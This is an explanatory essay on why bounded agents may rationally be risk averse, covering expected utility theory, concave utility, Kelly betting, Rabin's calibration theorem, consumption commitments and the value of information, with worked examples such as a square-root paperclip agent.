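# Why risk aversion arises for bounded agents: non-linear losses and the value of information

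## Gambles, expected utility and three meanings of risk aversion

Risk aversion is a preference for safer options over riskier ones that pay as much or more on average. For example, people buy fire insurance even though insurers must collect more than they pay out, so the average customer loses money. The standard account of such choices is expected utility theory, which ranks the uncertain options of an agent (a person, a firm, a program or anything else that chooses) by their average utility, a number that stands for how much the agent wants each outcome. The theory easily explains buying insurance, but it does not explain caution about utility itself. Yet much everyday caution looks like caution about utility, and it also seems sensible.

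Risk aversion might arise in bounded agents for two reasons. The first is that the harm from a loss can grow faster than its size. Losing three months' rent can be more than three times as bad for a tenant as losing one, because the tenant may lose the flat. The second is that an agent that accepts a gamble usually has to make other decisions before it learns the result, and it makes them with less information than if it had played safe. People often confuse these arguments with each other, or with the separate idea that an agent with little computing power should avoid complications. Distinguishing them requires some definitions.

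### One gamble, worked through

A gamble is an option with an uncertain outcome, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Decision theorists often call it a "lottery". In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson stresses that this is a technical term for any risky option for which the agent knows the probabilities, or finds it reasonable to act as if it did. A patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients faces a lottery in this sense.

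An even chance of 0 or 100 units of a resource such as money has an expected value of 50, which is the sum of each amount multiplied by its probability. If the agent's utility equals the square root of the amount it ends up with, getting 0 has utility 0 and getting 100 has utility 10. The expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is then 5.

The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that this agent values exactly as much as the gamble. It is 25, because the square root of 25 is 5, the gamble's expected utility. The agent would therefore take 26 for certain over the gamble, even though the gamble pays 50 on average.

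The risk premium is the difference between the average payoff and the certainty equivalent, here 50 − 25 = 25. The HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most income an agent would give up to be rid of the risk. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, tied the idea to insurance. For example, suppose the agent already owns 100 and has an even chance of losing all of it. It would pay up to 75 for full cover, which would leave it with a safe 25. The average loss accounts for 50 of that 75, and the remaining 25 is the risk premium.

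These results follow from the shape of the square root. The first 25 units add 5 to the agent's utility, and the next 75 add only 5 more. Utility is concave when each further unit adds less than the one before. If utility rose in a straight line with the amount, the certainty equivalent would be 50 and the premium zero. If it rose with the square of the amount, the certainty equivalent would be about 71 and the premium negative, so the agent would prefer the gamble to a sure 50.

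### The four axioms

So far the agent averages its utilities because the example assumed that it does. It could have looked only at the worst case, or marked gambles down for their spread. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for averaging that starts from preferences alone. They proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility whenever its preferences between gambles obey a few axioms. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists four, which in plain words come to this:

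- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

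Stefánsson adds a fifth axiom, that only the final probabilities matter. Four-axiom versions build this into the idea of a gamble. For example, a prize for tossing three heads in a row is worth the same as that prize for drawing the one yellow ball among eight, because both have a one-in-eight chance.

Much of the later argument relies on independence, a condition on how an agent ranks two gambles. The first gamble yields option A with probability p and option C otherwise; the second yields option B with probability p and C otherwise. Independence holds if, for any A, B and C and any p greater than 0 and no greater than 1, the agent likes the first gamble at least as much as the second if and only if it likes A at least as much as B. An agent that maximises expected utility always satisfies this condition, because the C terms in p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) ≥ p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(C) cancel, and dividing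 by p leaves u(A) ≥ u(B).

A well-known defence of the transitivity axiom is that an agent with circular preferences will pay a little in a round of trades that returns it to where it began, and can repeat the round until its money is gone. Stefánsson defends continuity against people who say they would accept no chance of death for £10, observing that the same people would cross a road to pick up a £10 note. Completeness is harder to defend. Stefánsson quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 doubted that rationality requires a definite ranking of every conceivable gamble, including ones the agent will never meet. That doubt is stronger for an agent with little time to think. Independence is the most criticised axiom, and some of its critics think it overlooks the disadvantage of waiting for an outcome.

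The proof also shows where the averaging comes from. Princeton University's lecture notes *Risk Aversion* (2009) sketch the construction, which starts with the best and worst of the available gambles. For each other gamble, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that gamble and a mix that yields the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p can serve as the gamble's utility.

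The square-root agent illustrates this, with a sure 100 as the best option and a sure 0 as the worst. The agent is indifferent between a sure 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100, so 25 has utility 0.5 on this new scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Now suppose the agent is offered an even chance of 25 or 100. By independence, we can replace the 25 with an even chance of 0 or 100 without making the gamble better or worse for the agent. After the swap, the probability of getting 100 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75. So the even chance of 25 or 100 has utility 0.75, the average of the utilities of 25 and 100. This averaging follows from the axioms and doesn't need to be assumed separately.

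Such an agent is by construction risk-neutral in utility. It is indifferent between a sure outcome with utility 0.75 and any gamble whose expected utility is 0.75, however widely the gamble's outcomes vary. The zero point and the unit can be chosen freely (the old scale, from 0 to 10, describes the same preferences), but no choice of scale can represent a preference for safe utility over risky utility.

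### Three things people mean by risk aversion

Much of the disagreement about whether risk aversion is rational comes from people using the term to mean different things. In a 2013 debate on the rationality forum LessWrong, the commenter Benelliott distinguished three meanings: diminishing returns in some resource, a dislike of histories in which one took risks, and risk aversion in utility.

The square-root agent has diminishing returns. It prefers a sure 50 to a gamble that averages 50 entirely because its utility curve is concave. This is what economists ordinarily mean by risk aversion, and nobody in the debate thought it irrational. It is always aversion to risk *in* something, and its strength depends on what that thing is and who holds it. *Risk aversion*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a forum about doing the most good, argues that people who give money away should be close to neutral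 about financial risk, because the good an extra pound can do falls off much more slowly than the pleasure it brings its owner.

An agent might instead dislike taking risks in itself. Such an agent would prefer a life that ends with 100 units earned from a salary to one that ends with the same 100 units won on a coin toss. Benelliott found this preference odd but not irrational. If the coin toss caused a sleepless night, the natural solution is to include that night in the description of the outcome, since "100 after a sleepless night" is a different outcome from "100".

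Expected utility theory cannot easily accommodate a penalty on the gamble itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern deliberately left such attitudes to gambling out, and Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, complained that readers kept misinterpreting their utilities because they forgot this. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* links the near absence of formal models of a taste for gambling to a conflict with stochastic dominance, roughly the rule that an agent should not turn down a gamble that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given payoff. For example, if the square-root agent subtracts 0.1 from the utility of every gamble, it will choose a sure 100 over an even chance of 100 or 101, although the gamble cannot leave it with less.

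Of the three meanings, risk aversion in utility is the contentious one. An agent is risk averse in this sense if it prefers a sure utility to a gamble with the same or a higher expected utility, even when the utilities already account for diminishing returns and the anxiety of taking risks. Expected utility theory rules this out, but whether it rules out a real mistake or only a misuse of words depends on where the utilities come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two starting points. One is to begin with preferences between gambles and derive the utilities from them, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Risk aversion in utility is then close to a contradiction in terms, because the curvature of the utility function already reflects any consistent reluctance to gamble.

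One can also begin with utilities, as a measure of how good the outcomes are for the agent, and then ask how the agent should rank gambles over those outcomes. Stefánsson imagines two people who both insist that each pound is worth as much to them as the last. Offered an even chance to win or lose £100, one accepts eagerly and the other declines. On the preference-first view, the one who declines is wrong about how much pounds are worth to her. On the utility-first view, she may be right about the pounds and also averse to risk, a combination that the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended as rational. According to Stefánsson, most economists still accept expected utility as a standard for how one *ought* to choose.

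### The exchange of 2012

Two LessWrong posts present the puzzle in its sharpest form. In the earlier one, *Risk aversion vs. concave utility function*, the user dvasya considered an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips it owns. The agent can choose between an even chance of 9 or 25 paperclips and a sure 16.5. The gamble averages 17 paperclips, but its expected utility is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, the utility of a sure 16, so the agent takes the 16.5. Dvasya did not object to this choice, because the agent gives up half a paperclip on average but no utility.

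Next, dvasya supposed that the agent strictly prefers a sure 16 paperclips to the gamble, though both have utility 4. Because the preference is strict, the agent will still choose the sure 16 if the chance of 25 paperclips rises slightly above one half. If it still does so at a 55% chance, it turns down an expected utility of 4.1 for a sure 4. It is then giving up expected utility for certainty, though utility is all it cares about, and dvasya concluded that such an agent cannot be rational. On this argument, no further caution is justified once payoffs are measured in utility.

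Given where utility comes from, that is nearly true by definition. The interesting reply is to accept the definition and question whether the payoffs have been measured correctly. In *Is risk aversion really irrational ?*, kilobug (2012) pointed out that a gamble takes time to resolve, and that the wait has two drawbacks which the list of prizes leaves out. The first is extra computation. Someone who has bought a lottery ticket and is deciding whether to mend a broken door must also consider the new house that a win would pay for, and must do the same with every other decision until the draw. The second is missing knowledge. Until the draw, the ticket-holder knows less about the future than someone who kept the money, and plans worse for that reason alone. To show that this second drawback does not depend on limited computing power, kilobug worked through some bets for an agent that wants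 paperclips and has computing power to spare.

Readers soon confused the disadvantage of limited computing power with that of missing information. The top-rated comment summarised the article as a point about limited computational power, and kilobug added that losing knowledge hurts "even with lots of computing power". A commenter, steven0461, gave a good example. If you like soup and steak equally, you would still prefer either one for certain to a gamble between them, because you would know whether to fetch a spoon or a knife. With the gamble, more thinking can't tell you which to fetch, because you are missing a fact. In chess, by contrast, both players can see the whole position, but neither has enough computing power to work out the best move.

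A bounded agent has too little time, memory or computation to work out the best choice exactly. All humans and computers are bounded. An unbounded agent could work out the best choice given what it knows, but it still might not know how a coin will land. An agent's caution comes from limited computation if a faster processor would reduce it, and from missing information if only seeing the coin's outcome in advance would.

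The reply by kilobug gives a reason not to value a gamble by its prizes and probabilities alone, since an agent may have to make decisions before the result is known. It does not logically refute dvasya, however. Another commenter, Vaniver, objected that utility is by definition whatever an agent is risk-neutral about, so anyone who turns down the higher expected utility has measured the utilities wrongly. If waiting for the result lowers utility, the calculation should include that loss, and a gamble that still has the higher expected utility is worth taking. The lack of knowledge also doesn't affect every gamble. A further commenter noted that a bet that pays out within seconds leaves hardly any time to make a bad decision.

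## Losses that grow faster than their size

A bet that pays out within seconds can still be a mistake if losing would hurt more than winning would help. The square-root agent would value an even chance of 0 or 100 at only 25, even if the coin landed at once. Any agent with concave utility values a gamble at less than its average payoff, and the size of the gap depends on how sharply the agent's utility curve bends over the amounts at stake.

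### From a bent curve to a risk premium

The reason is Jensen's inequality: if utility is concave, the utility of a gamble's average payoff is at least as high as the average of its utilities. For a gamble that yields x with probability p and y otherwise,

u(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

This also holds for gambles with more than two outcomes. The tangent line to a concave utility curve at the gamble's average payoff never falls below the curve, so the utility of each outcome is at most the line's height at that outcome. Because the line is straight, these heights average out to the utility of the average payoff, so the gamble's expected utility can't exceed that value. For the square-root agent, the tangent line at 50 has height 3.5 at 0 and 10.6 at 100. These heights average 7.07, the square root of 50, while the gamble's expected utility is 5.

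The certainty equivalent has the same utility as the gamble. If more is always better, it therefore can't exceed the average payoff, so the risk premium can't be negative. The premium is positive whenever the curve bends between the outcomes.

In the 1960s Pratt and the economist Kenneth Arrow independently arrived at a measure of the bend:

A(w) = −u''(w)/u'(w).

Here w is the agent's wealth, u' is the slope of its utility curve, and u'' is the rate at which that slope changes, which is negative for a concave curve. Dividing by u' makes A independent of the arbitrary unit of utility, because doubling every utility doubles both u' and u''.

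The measure gives a quick estimate of the premium. Suppose the agent faces a small gamble that averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean). Paying a premium π to avoid the gamble costs about π·u'(w) in utility. Accepting it costs about −½σ²·u''(w), because gains and losses cancel except for the effect of the bend. The agent is indifferent when the two costs are equal, which gives

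π ≈ ½ · A(w) · σ².

For the square-root agent, A(w) is 1/(2w). If it owns 100 and tosses a coin for 10, the variance is 100 and the formula gives a premium of 0.25, which is nearly exact. If it tosses for 20, the premium is about 1. Doubling the stake quadruples the premium, so an agent that is sensibly wary of large gambles should hardly care about small ones. (The formula is only for small gambles. For the even chance of 0 or 100 it gives 12.5, half the true premium.)

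Economists mostly use two families of utility functions:

- Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA): u(x) = −e^(−rx)/r, for which A equals r at every level of wealth.
- Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA): u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln x when γ = 1, for which A equals γ/x.

A CARA agent with r = 0.01 would pay about 43 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 100, whether it owns a thousand or a million. A CRRA agent would pay less to avoid the same bet as it grew richer, but it would be equally willing to bet a tenth of its wealth however rich it was. The square-root agent is a CRRA agent with γ = ½.

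It is hard to tell from the formula whether a given γ is large. Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics 14.13 Lectures 7 and 8*, from a course at MIT, illustrates this with a person whose wealth is equally likely to be $50,000 or $100,000, an average of $75,000.

| γ | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,711 | $4,289 |
| 2 | $66,667 | $8,333 |
| 5 | $58,566 | $16,434 |
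| 10 | $53,991 | $21,009 |
| 30 | $51,209 | $23,791 |

Someone with γ = 30 would give up nearly all the possible gain for certainty, and Schilbach remarks that such a person would probably never leave the house. Economists often assume a γ between 0 and 2, because this range fits how people behave when the stakes are high.

### Blood, rent and ruin

Some losses, such as blood loss, do disproportionate harm as they grow because of how the body works. A person who weighs 70 kg has about five litres of blood and can donate half a litre without harm. *Relative blood loss in forensic medicine* (Potente, Ramsthaler and colleagues, 2020) describes the classification that emergency doctors use. It treats a loss of up to 15% as equivalent to a donation, and a loss of more than 40% as likely to kill within minutes unless doctors intervene very aggressively. *Spontaneous Heterotopic Pregnancy Associated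 with Massive Intraperitoneal Haemorrhage* puts that upper threshold at about two litres for a 70 kg patient. *A Toolbox to Investigate the Impact of Impaired Oxygen Delivery* reports that more than 30% of patients who lose more than this threshold die.

Four people can each lose half a litre of blood without serious harm, but one person who loses two litres may die. Anyone forced to choose between losing one litre for certain and an even chance of losing none or two should therefore choose the certain litre, even though the average loss is the same.

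The exact thresholds are doubtful. Potente and colleagues reviewed 80 autopsies of people who had bled internally and found that about half had lost less than 30% of their estimated blood volume. Many of these people also had other injuries or illnesses. The researchers want doctors to stop using the percentages, but they accept that small losses are harmless. If nobody knows where a particular patient's threshold lies, the risk of death rises steeply over a range of losses instead of jumping at one point, but the first half-litre is still far less dangerous than the fourth.

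The harm from losing money often jumps when too little is left for a necessary payment. A tenant who has £1,300 and owes £1,000 in rent on Friday can lose £300 with little harm, but she may be evicted if she loses another £100. In the comments on kilobug's article, Dmytry argued that money has little utility apart from the things it buys, so its utility curve is "jagged, with steps and plateaus". A smooth curve like the square root conveniently summarizes many such steps.

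Ruin is a more extreme case. kilobug's paperclip agent, whose utility is also a square root, can give up 9 paperclips for a 20% chance of winning 100, an average gain of 11. It accepts if it owns 16 or 27 paperclips. If it owns exactly 9, it refuses, because losing would leave it with nothing and the bet would lower its expected utility from 3 to 2. The article at first described owning no paperclips as the agent's worst nightmare, until the commenter orthonormal pointed out that this contradicts the square-root curve, where going from one paperclip to none is no worse than going from four to one.

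Ruin can be much worse than a smooth utility curve implies, because it also rules out every later opportunity. Suppose an agent has 1 unit of money and cares only about its average final wealth. Tomorrow it will be able to invest up to 1 unit, which is certain to triple. Today someone offers it a bet with an even chance of losing its 1 unit or gaining 1.2. The bet would raise its average wealth today from 1 to 1.1. If the agent declines, it ends up with 3. If it accepts and wins, it has 2.2 today and 4.2 tomorrow, but if it loses, it has nothing to invest and ends up with 0. Accepting therefore gives an average of 2.1, so the agent should decline. It has good reason to be cautious with its wealth today even though its utility is linear in final wealth.

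### How much to stake on a favourable bet

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on a favourable bet that comes round again and again. Suppose an agent wins an even-money bet with probability 0.6 and stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets about 60% are wins, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, approaches

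g(f) = 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f).

This is highest where its slope is zero, that is, where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f). The solution is f = 0.2, so the agent should stake 20% of its wealth. For an even-money bet won with probability p, the Kelly fraction is 2p − 1.

Larger stakes raise the average outcome but lower the typical one. After 100 bets of 20% of current wealth, the median bettor has about 7.5 times the starting wealth, and the average over all possible sequences is about 50 times. At 40%, the average rises to about 2,200 times, but the median bettor has lost about a fifth of the starting wealth. Nearly all of that average comes from rare sequences with unusually many wins.

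Kelly's calculation assumes that the agent knows the odds, can stake any fraction of its wealth, and reinvests all its winnings. It also assumes that one bet's result doesn't affect the next and that each bet pays out before the next begins (overlapping bets need a different calculation). Under these conditions, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, given enough bets.

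The economist Paul Samuelson objected for years to treating this as a reason for everyone to bet that way. A bettor who will almost certainly finish ahead can still have lower expected utility, because the unlikely sequences in which the bolder bettor wins enormously still count. Kelly's fraction is right for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, but other CRRA agents should stake different fractions. In this example, an agent with γ = 2 should stake about 10%, and the square-root agent about 38%. The square-root agent's median wealth has barely grown after 100 bets, but it has made no mistake by its own standards. Its best fraction is the same for one bet as for a thousand, so it has no reason to switch to 20% over a longer run.

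An agent with utility linear in wealth should stake everything every time. After ten bets it has a 99.4% chance of being broke and a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times its original wealth, so on average it ends with about 6 times what it started with. The earlier agent was cautious about ruin because it could triple only one unit, however rich it became. Here the opportunities grow in proportion to wealth, so for a linear agent the possible fortune outweighs the likely ruin.

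Saying that losses grow faster than their size requires a way to measure size. *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Yonatan Aumann, 2016) gives the example of someone who prefers an office at 40°F to an even chance of 30°F or 60°F. Whether she is risk averse depends on the thermometer's scale, which is arbitrary. Aumann instead builds a scale from the agent's choices between certain outcomes, such as how much it would give up today to have more tomorrow. Curvature in the value of money on that scale reflects diminishing returns, and any further curvature in utility is risk aversion proper.

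The distinction matters over a long series of comparable gambles. Aumann shows that if an agent has this further bend and takes the certainty equivalent every time, it will eventually, with probability 1, have an outcome it likes less than the one the gambles would have given it. This is not guaranteed for an agent whose caution comes only from diminishing returns. So an agent that faces many similar choices has good reason to ask whether its caution comes from diminishing returns alone or also from the further bend.

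### When curvature favours the gamble

A utility curve can also bend upwards, so that each further unit adds more than the one before. Jensen's inequality then reverses, and the agent prefers a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a bend to explain why the same household might buy both fire insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed a curve that is concave at low incomes, convex in the middle and concave again at the top. A household near the top of the low-income range insures its home because a fire would push it down a steep part of the curve. It also buys a lottery ticket because a big win would carry it across the convex section into a different social class.

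Suppose a foraging bird needs 10 units of food by dusk to survive the night. One patch reliably yields 8, and another yields 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the bird will certainly die if it chooses the reliable patch and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. If it needed only 6 units, it would always survive on the reliable patch and would die half the time on the variable one. According to what behavioural ecologists call the energy-budget rule, an animal should avoid variance if the average yield is enough to survive on and seek it otherwise.

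The bird should even accept a worse average. If it needs 10, a patch that yields 0 or 12 is better than a certain 8, although the patch averages only 6. Dmytry described a similar choice for a person. You have $100 today, and tomorrow you can pay $110 for a 10% chance of winning $1 million. Your only way to raise the missing $10 is a bet that wins $10 or loses $100 with equal probability. The bet loses $45 on average, but you should probably take it if being broke until payday is tolerable. If tomorrow's ticket costs $100 instead, you should certainly refuse the bet.

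So a threshold encourages caution in an agent safely above it and recklessness in one about to miss it. For the tenant with £1,300, losses hurt more than in proportion to their size, but once she has lost the flat, the next £100 may matter much less.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Many people turn down small bets that are slightly in their favour. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that explaining this with concave utility has absurd consequences. Schilbach illustrates the theorem with Johnny, who maximises expected utility, has a concave utility curve and, however rich he is, turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Johnny must then also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount, even billions.

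Because Johnny refuses the small bet, the next $11 above his current wealth are worth no more to him than the last $10 below it. His utility curve is concave, so those last $10 are worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $11. The next $11 are therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $11. Since he refuses the bet at every level of wealth, each $11 block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one below it.

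Let V be the value to him of the $11 just below his current wealth. Each $11 block above that is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it, so any gain, however large, is worth at most V × (10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 10V. Going down, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the block above it, so the first nine blocks, or $99, are worth more than 13.5V. No prize can therefore make up for a $99 loss.

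The LessWrong post *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours* shows that someone who refuses a small bet only below a certain level of wealth can still have to refuse a very favorable large one. Its character Neville refuses an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $55 only while he has less than $20,000. With $15,000, he must refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or gaining $150,000. If the utility of his 15,000th dollar is one unit, the loss would take away at least 2,937 units, while the first $5,040 of the gain would add at most 1,143. Each dollar beyond that adds less than 0.012 units, so he would need about $149,000 on top of the $5,040 to break even.

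The Arrow-Pratt formula leads to the same conclusion. Schilbach calculates that someone with $20,000 who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must have a γ above 18.2. The bet gains $5 on average and has a variance of 11,025, so a person refuses it only if ½ · A · 11,025 exceeds 5. Multiplying that threshold for A by $20,000 gives a γ of about 18. Someone with that γ would accept roughly $52,000 in place of the even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. By contrast, an agent with logarithmic utility refuses the $100 bet only if it owns less than $1,100. Another LessWrong post, *Rabin's Paradox*, concludes that refusing makes sense for someone close to starvation and ruin, and that students who refuse are showing loss aversion, a dislike of losses as such.

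Abandoning expected utility theory is not enough to escape the problem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, proved that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to it. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises a reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who avoid the problem by keeping expected utility but applying it to income instead of total wealth. This may describe people well, but it gives up part of the original justification. If a $10 loss hurts equally whether the loser is rich or about to miss the rent, then it can't hurt because it threatens the rent or risks ruin. Not every refusal reveals a utility curve either, since some people suspect that the bet is rigged and some may judge small bets unreliably.

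### Fixed commitments

Chetty and Szeidl (2007), in *Consumption Commitments and Risk Preferences*, offer the best defence of curved utility as an explanation for aversion to moderate losses. Many households spend much of their budget on things that are costly to change and that they rarely adjust, such as housing, so a loss falls on the rest of their spending. Suppose a household has £2,000 a month, owes £1,000 of it in rent, and has utility equal to the logarithm of what it can spend freely. Losing £200 cuts its income by 10% but its free spending by 20%. It would pay about £20 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing £200, twice what it would pay if it could adjust all its spending.

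After a large enough loss, the household moves somewhere cheaper and can spread the damage over its whole budget. Its aversion to very large losses is therefore weaker than its aversion to moderate ones would suggest. Large gains can have a similar effect, since only a big win pays for a move to a better home. Chetty and Szeidl show that commitments can create a motive to buy lottery tickets, and that the kinks at which households move produce a curve resembling Friedman and Savage's without special assumptions about social class. Their data on how households adjust their spending after losing a job are consistent with the model.

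Commitments weaken Rabin's argument in two ways. His theorem requires the utility curve to be concave throughout, and it is not concave where the household switches homes. Commitments also allow γ to be high for moderate losses and low for large ones. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, the working paper behind the article, used differences in unemployment insurance laws to estimate that the local γ is about ten times the global one.

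A tenfold amplification is enough for some of Rabin's cases, since it would raise a γ of 2 to 20, just above the 18.2 needed to refuse the $100 bet with wealth of $20,000. But refusing to risk $10 for $11 at the same wealth takes a γ of about 180, and a $10 loss wouldn't force anyone to give up a flat. The amplification also depends on timing. *Preferences for risk in dynamic models with adjustment costs* (2014) examined households that can put off moving and found that the demand for large lotteries can disappear. Households that delay may even tolerate moderate risks better than they would if moving were free, depending on how their impatience compares with the interest rate.

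## What an unresolved gamble does to the next decision

A household that loses income usually knows how much it has lost before it decides whether to move, but with many other gambles the decision comes first. In a simple example from steven0461, a diner likes soup and steak equally but has to fetch a spoon or a knife before she finds out which is coming. Suppose either meal is worth 1 to her with the right utensil, and having the wrong one reduces that by c. If she knows which meal is coming, she fetches the right utensil and the meal is worth 1. If the cook chooses by tossing a coin that she can't see, whichever utensil she fetches will be wrong half the time, so the meal is worth 1 − c/2 on average.

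She likes both meals equally, so concave utility does not cause this loss. She loses because she has to pick one utensil for two possible meals, and the loss shrinks the better she can predict the meal. If soup has probability p, she fetches the utensil for the likelier meal and expects 1 − c·min(p, 1 − p). With a 90% chance of soup, she loses only a tenth of c on average. She could also carry both utensils. When the coin is fair, she will do so if the nuisance is a smaller loss than c/2, and the toss then lowers her payoff only by that nuisance.

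### The value of information

Let x be the outcome of a gamble, a the action that the agent has to choose, and u(x, a) the utility of the two together. An agent that learns x first can choose the best action for each outcome, so its expected utility is E[max over a of u(x, a)], where E stands for the average weighted by probabilities. An agent that has to act first must choose one action for all the outcomes, and the best it can expect is max over a of E[u(x, a)]. The value of information is the difference between the two:

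VOI = E[max over a of u(x, a)] − max over a of E[u(x, a)].

For the diner with a fair coin and no wish to carry two utensils, this is 1 − (1 − c/2) = c/2.

The same equation gives the value of an unresolved gamble as the average of what its outcomes would be worth if the agent knew which one was coming, minus the value of information. Suppose c is 0.2 and the two meals in the coin toss would each be worth 1 to the diner if she knew which was coming. The toss is then worth only 0.9, so she will turn it down for a sure meal worth 0.95. She is maximising expected utility over meals and utensils together, but anyone who looked only at the meals would conclude that she was averse to risk in utility itself.

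The value of information is never negative for an agent that maximises expected utility. To prove this, take any action b. For each outcome x, the best action is at least as good as b, so max over a of u(x, a) ≥ u(x, b). Averaging both sides over the outcomes gives

E[max over a of u(x, a)] ≥ E[u(x, b)].

This is true for every b, including the action an uninformed agent would choose, so the informed agent's expected utility is at least as high as the uninformed agent's. The two are equal exactly when the uninformed agent's choice is also a best action for every outcome with positive probability. For example, if the diner ate both meals with a fork, she would gain nothing from seeing the coin.

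The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that also covers evidence which only shifts the probabilities. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version on two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Ramsey considered how the expected utility of the best action depends on the probability of some unknown fact, and argued that the resulting curve bends upwards. For the diner, the curve is a V with its lowest point where soup and steak are equally likely. New evidence will move the probability up or down, but the agent expects no change on average. By Jensen's inequality, the agent expects to gain from the evidence, or at least not to lose.

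Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example with two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either wins $1 or loses $2, for an average loss of 50 cents, so it is better not to bet. But one horse has a three-in-four chance of winning if it rains, and the other has the same chance if the sun shines. Someone who hears an accurate weather forecast can back the favoured horse and gain 25 cents on average. The forecast is therefore worth 25 cents, even though a quarter of the bets will still lose.

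Good's theorem assumes that the information is free and that getting it changes nothing else. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up before it is needed. The agent must also have the same options before and after it learns the result. Insurance doesn't meet this condition, since a householder can't buy cover against a fire that everyone knows has already happened.

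Another assumption, which matters more for bounded agents, is that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly on what it learns and then choose the best action. Neth shows that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the bettor might misread the forecast and back the wrong horse, which would lose her $1.25 on average. If she thinks the chance of this is above one in six, and she can't trust herself to ignore the forecast once she has heard it, she should not listen to it.

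The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates its actions. An evidential decision theorist ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that she had performed them. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would leave a visible $1,000 behind. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look into the box, because she would take both sums after looking, whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's general conclusion clearly false. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking first is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer. The diner's case meets that condition, because she would fetch a spoon for soup and a knife for steak.

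### Two bets and a day's delay

kilobug gave the paperclip agent, with its square-root utility, 9 paperclips to start with and offered it two bets. The first is a choice between 7 more for certain and an even chance of 18 more or none. The second is the bet that could ruin it, in which it pays 9 for a 20% chance of winning 100.

| Paperclips when it decides on bet 2 | Expected utility if it refuses bet 2 | Expected utility if it accepts bet 2 |
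|---|---|---|
| 16 (refused bet 1) | 4.00 | 4.19 |
| 9 (accepted bet 1 and lost) | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 27 (accepted bet 1 and won) | 5.20 | 5.57 |
| 9 or 27 (accepted bet 1, result unknown) | 4.10 | 3.78 |

Suppose first that the coin for bet 1 lands immediately. If the agent accepts bet 1, it then accepts bet 2 after a win and refuses it after a loss. Accepting bet 1 is therefore worth 4.28, the average of 5.57 and 3. Refusing bet 1 is worth 4.19, so the agent accepts bet 1.

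Now suppose that the prizes and probabilities of both bets stay the same, but the coin lands tomorrow and the agent has to decide on bet 2 today. If it has accepted bet 1, it must make the same decision about bet 2 whether it is going to win or lose. Refusing bet 2 is then better, and leaves it with an expected utility of 4.10. This is less than the 4.19 it gets by refusing bet 1 and accepting bet 2, so it should now do that instead. In kilobug's example, the sure 7 paperclips also arrive a day late, so an agent that refuses bet 1 has no more paperclips when it decides on bet 2 than an agent that accepts bet 1. Its only advantage is that it knows how many it will have.

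The value of information is 4.283 − 4.098, or about 0.185. All of it comes from the one-half chance that the agent wins the coin toss, in which case accepting bet 2 would gain it 0.37. An agent that has already accepted bet 1 should pay up to about 1.3 paperclips to see the coin before deciding on bet 2. If the agent knows before deciding on bet 1 that it can buy this information for less than about 0.7 paperclips, it should accept bet 1 after all.

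An agent seldom knows which bets it will be offered, as kilobug pointed out. Suppose bet 2 is offered with probability q. If the agent refuses bet 1, its expected utility is 4 without bet 2 and 4.185 with it, or 4 + 0.185q overall. If it accepts bet 1, it will refuse bet 2 if it is offered, so its expected utility is 4.098. The two are equal when q is 0.098/0.185, or about 53%. The agent should refuse bet 1 if q is higher than that and accept it if q is lower. If the coin for bet 1 landed at once, the agent should accept bet 1 for any value of q.

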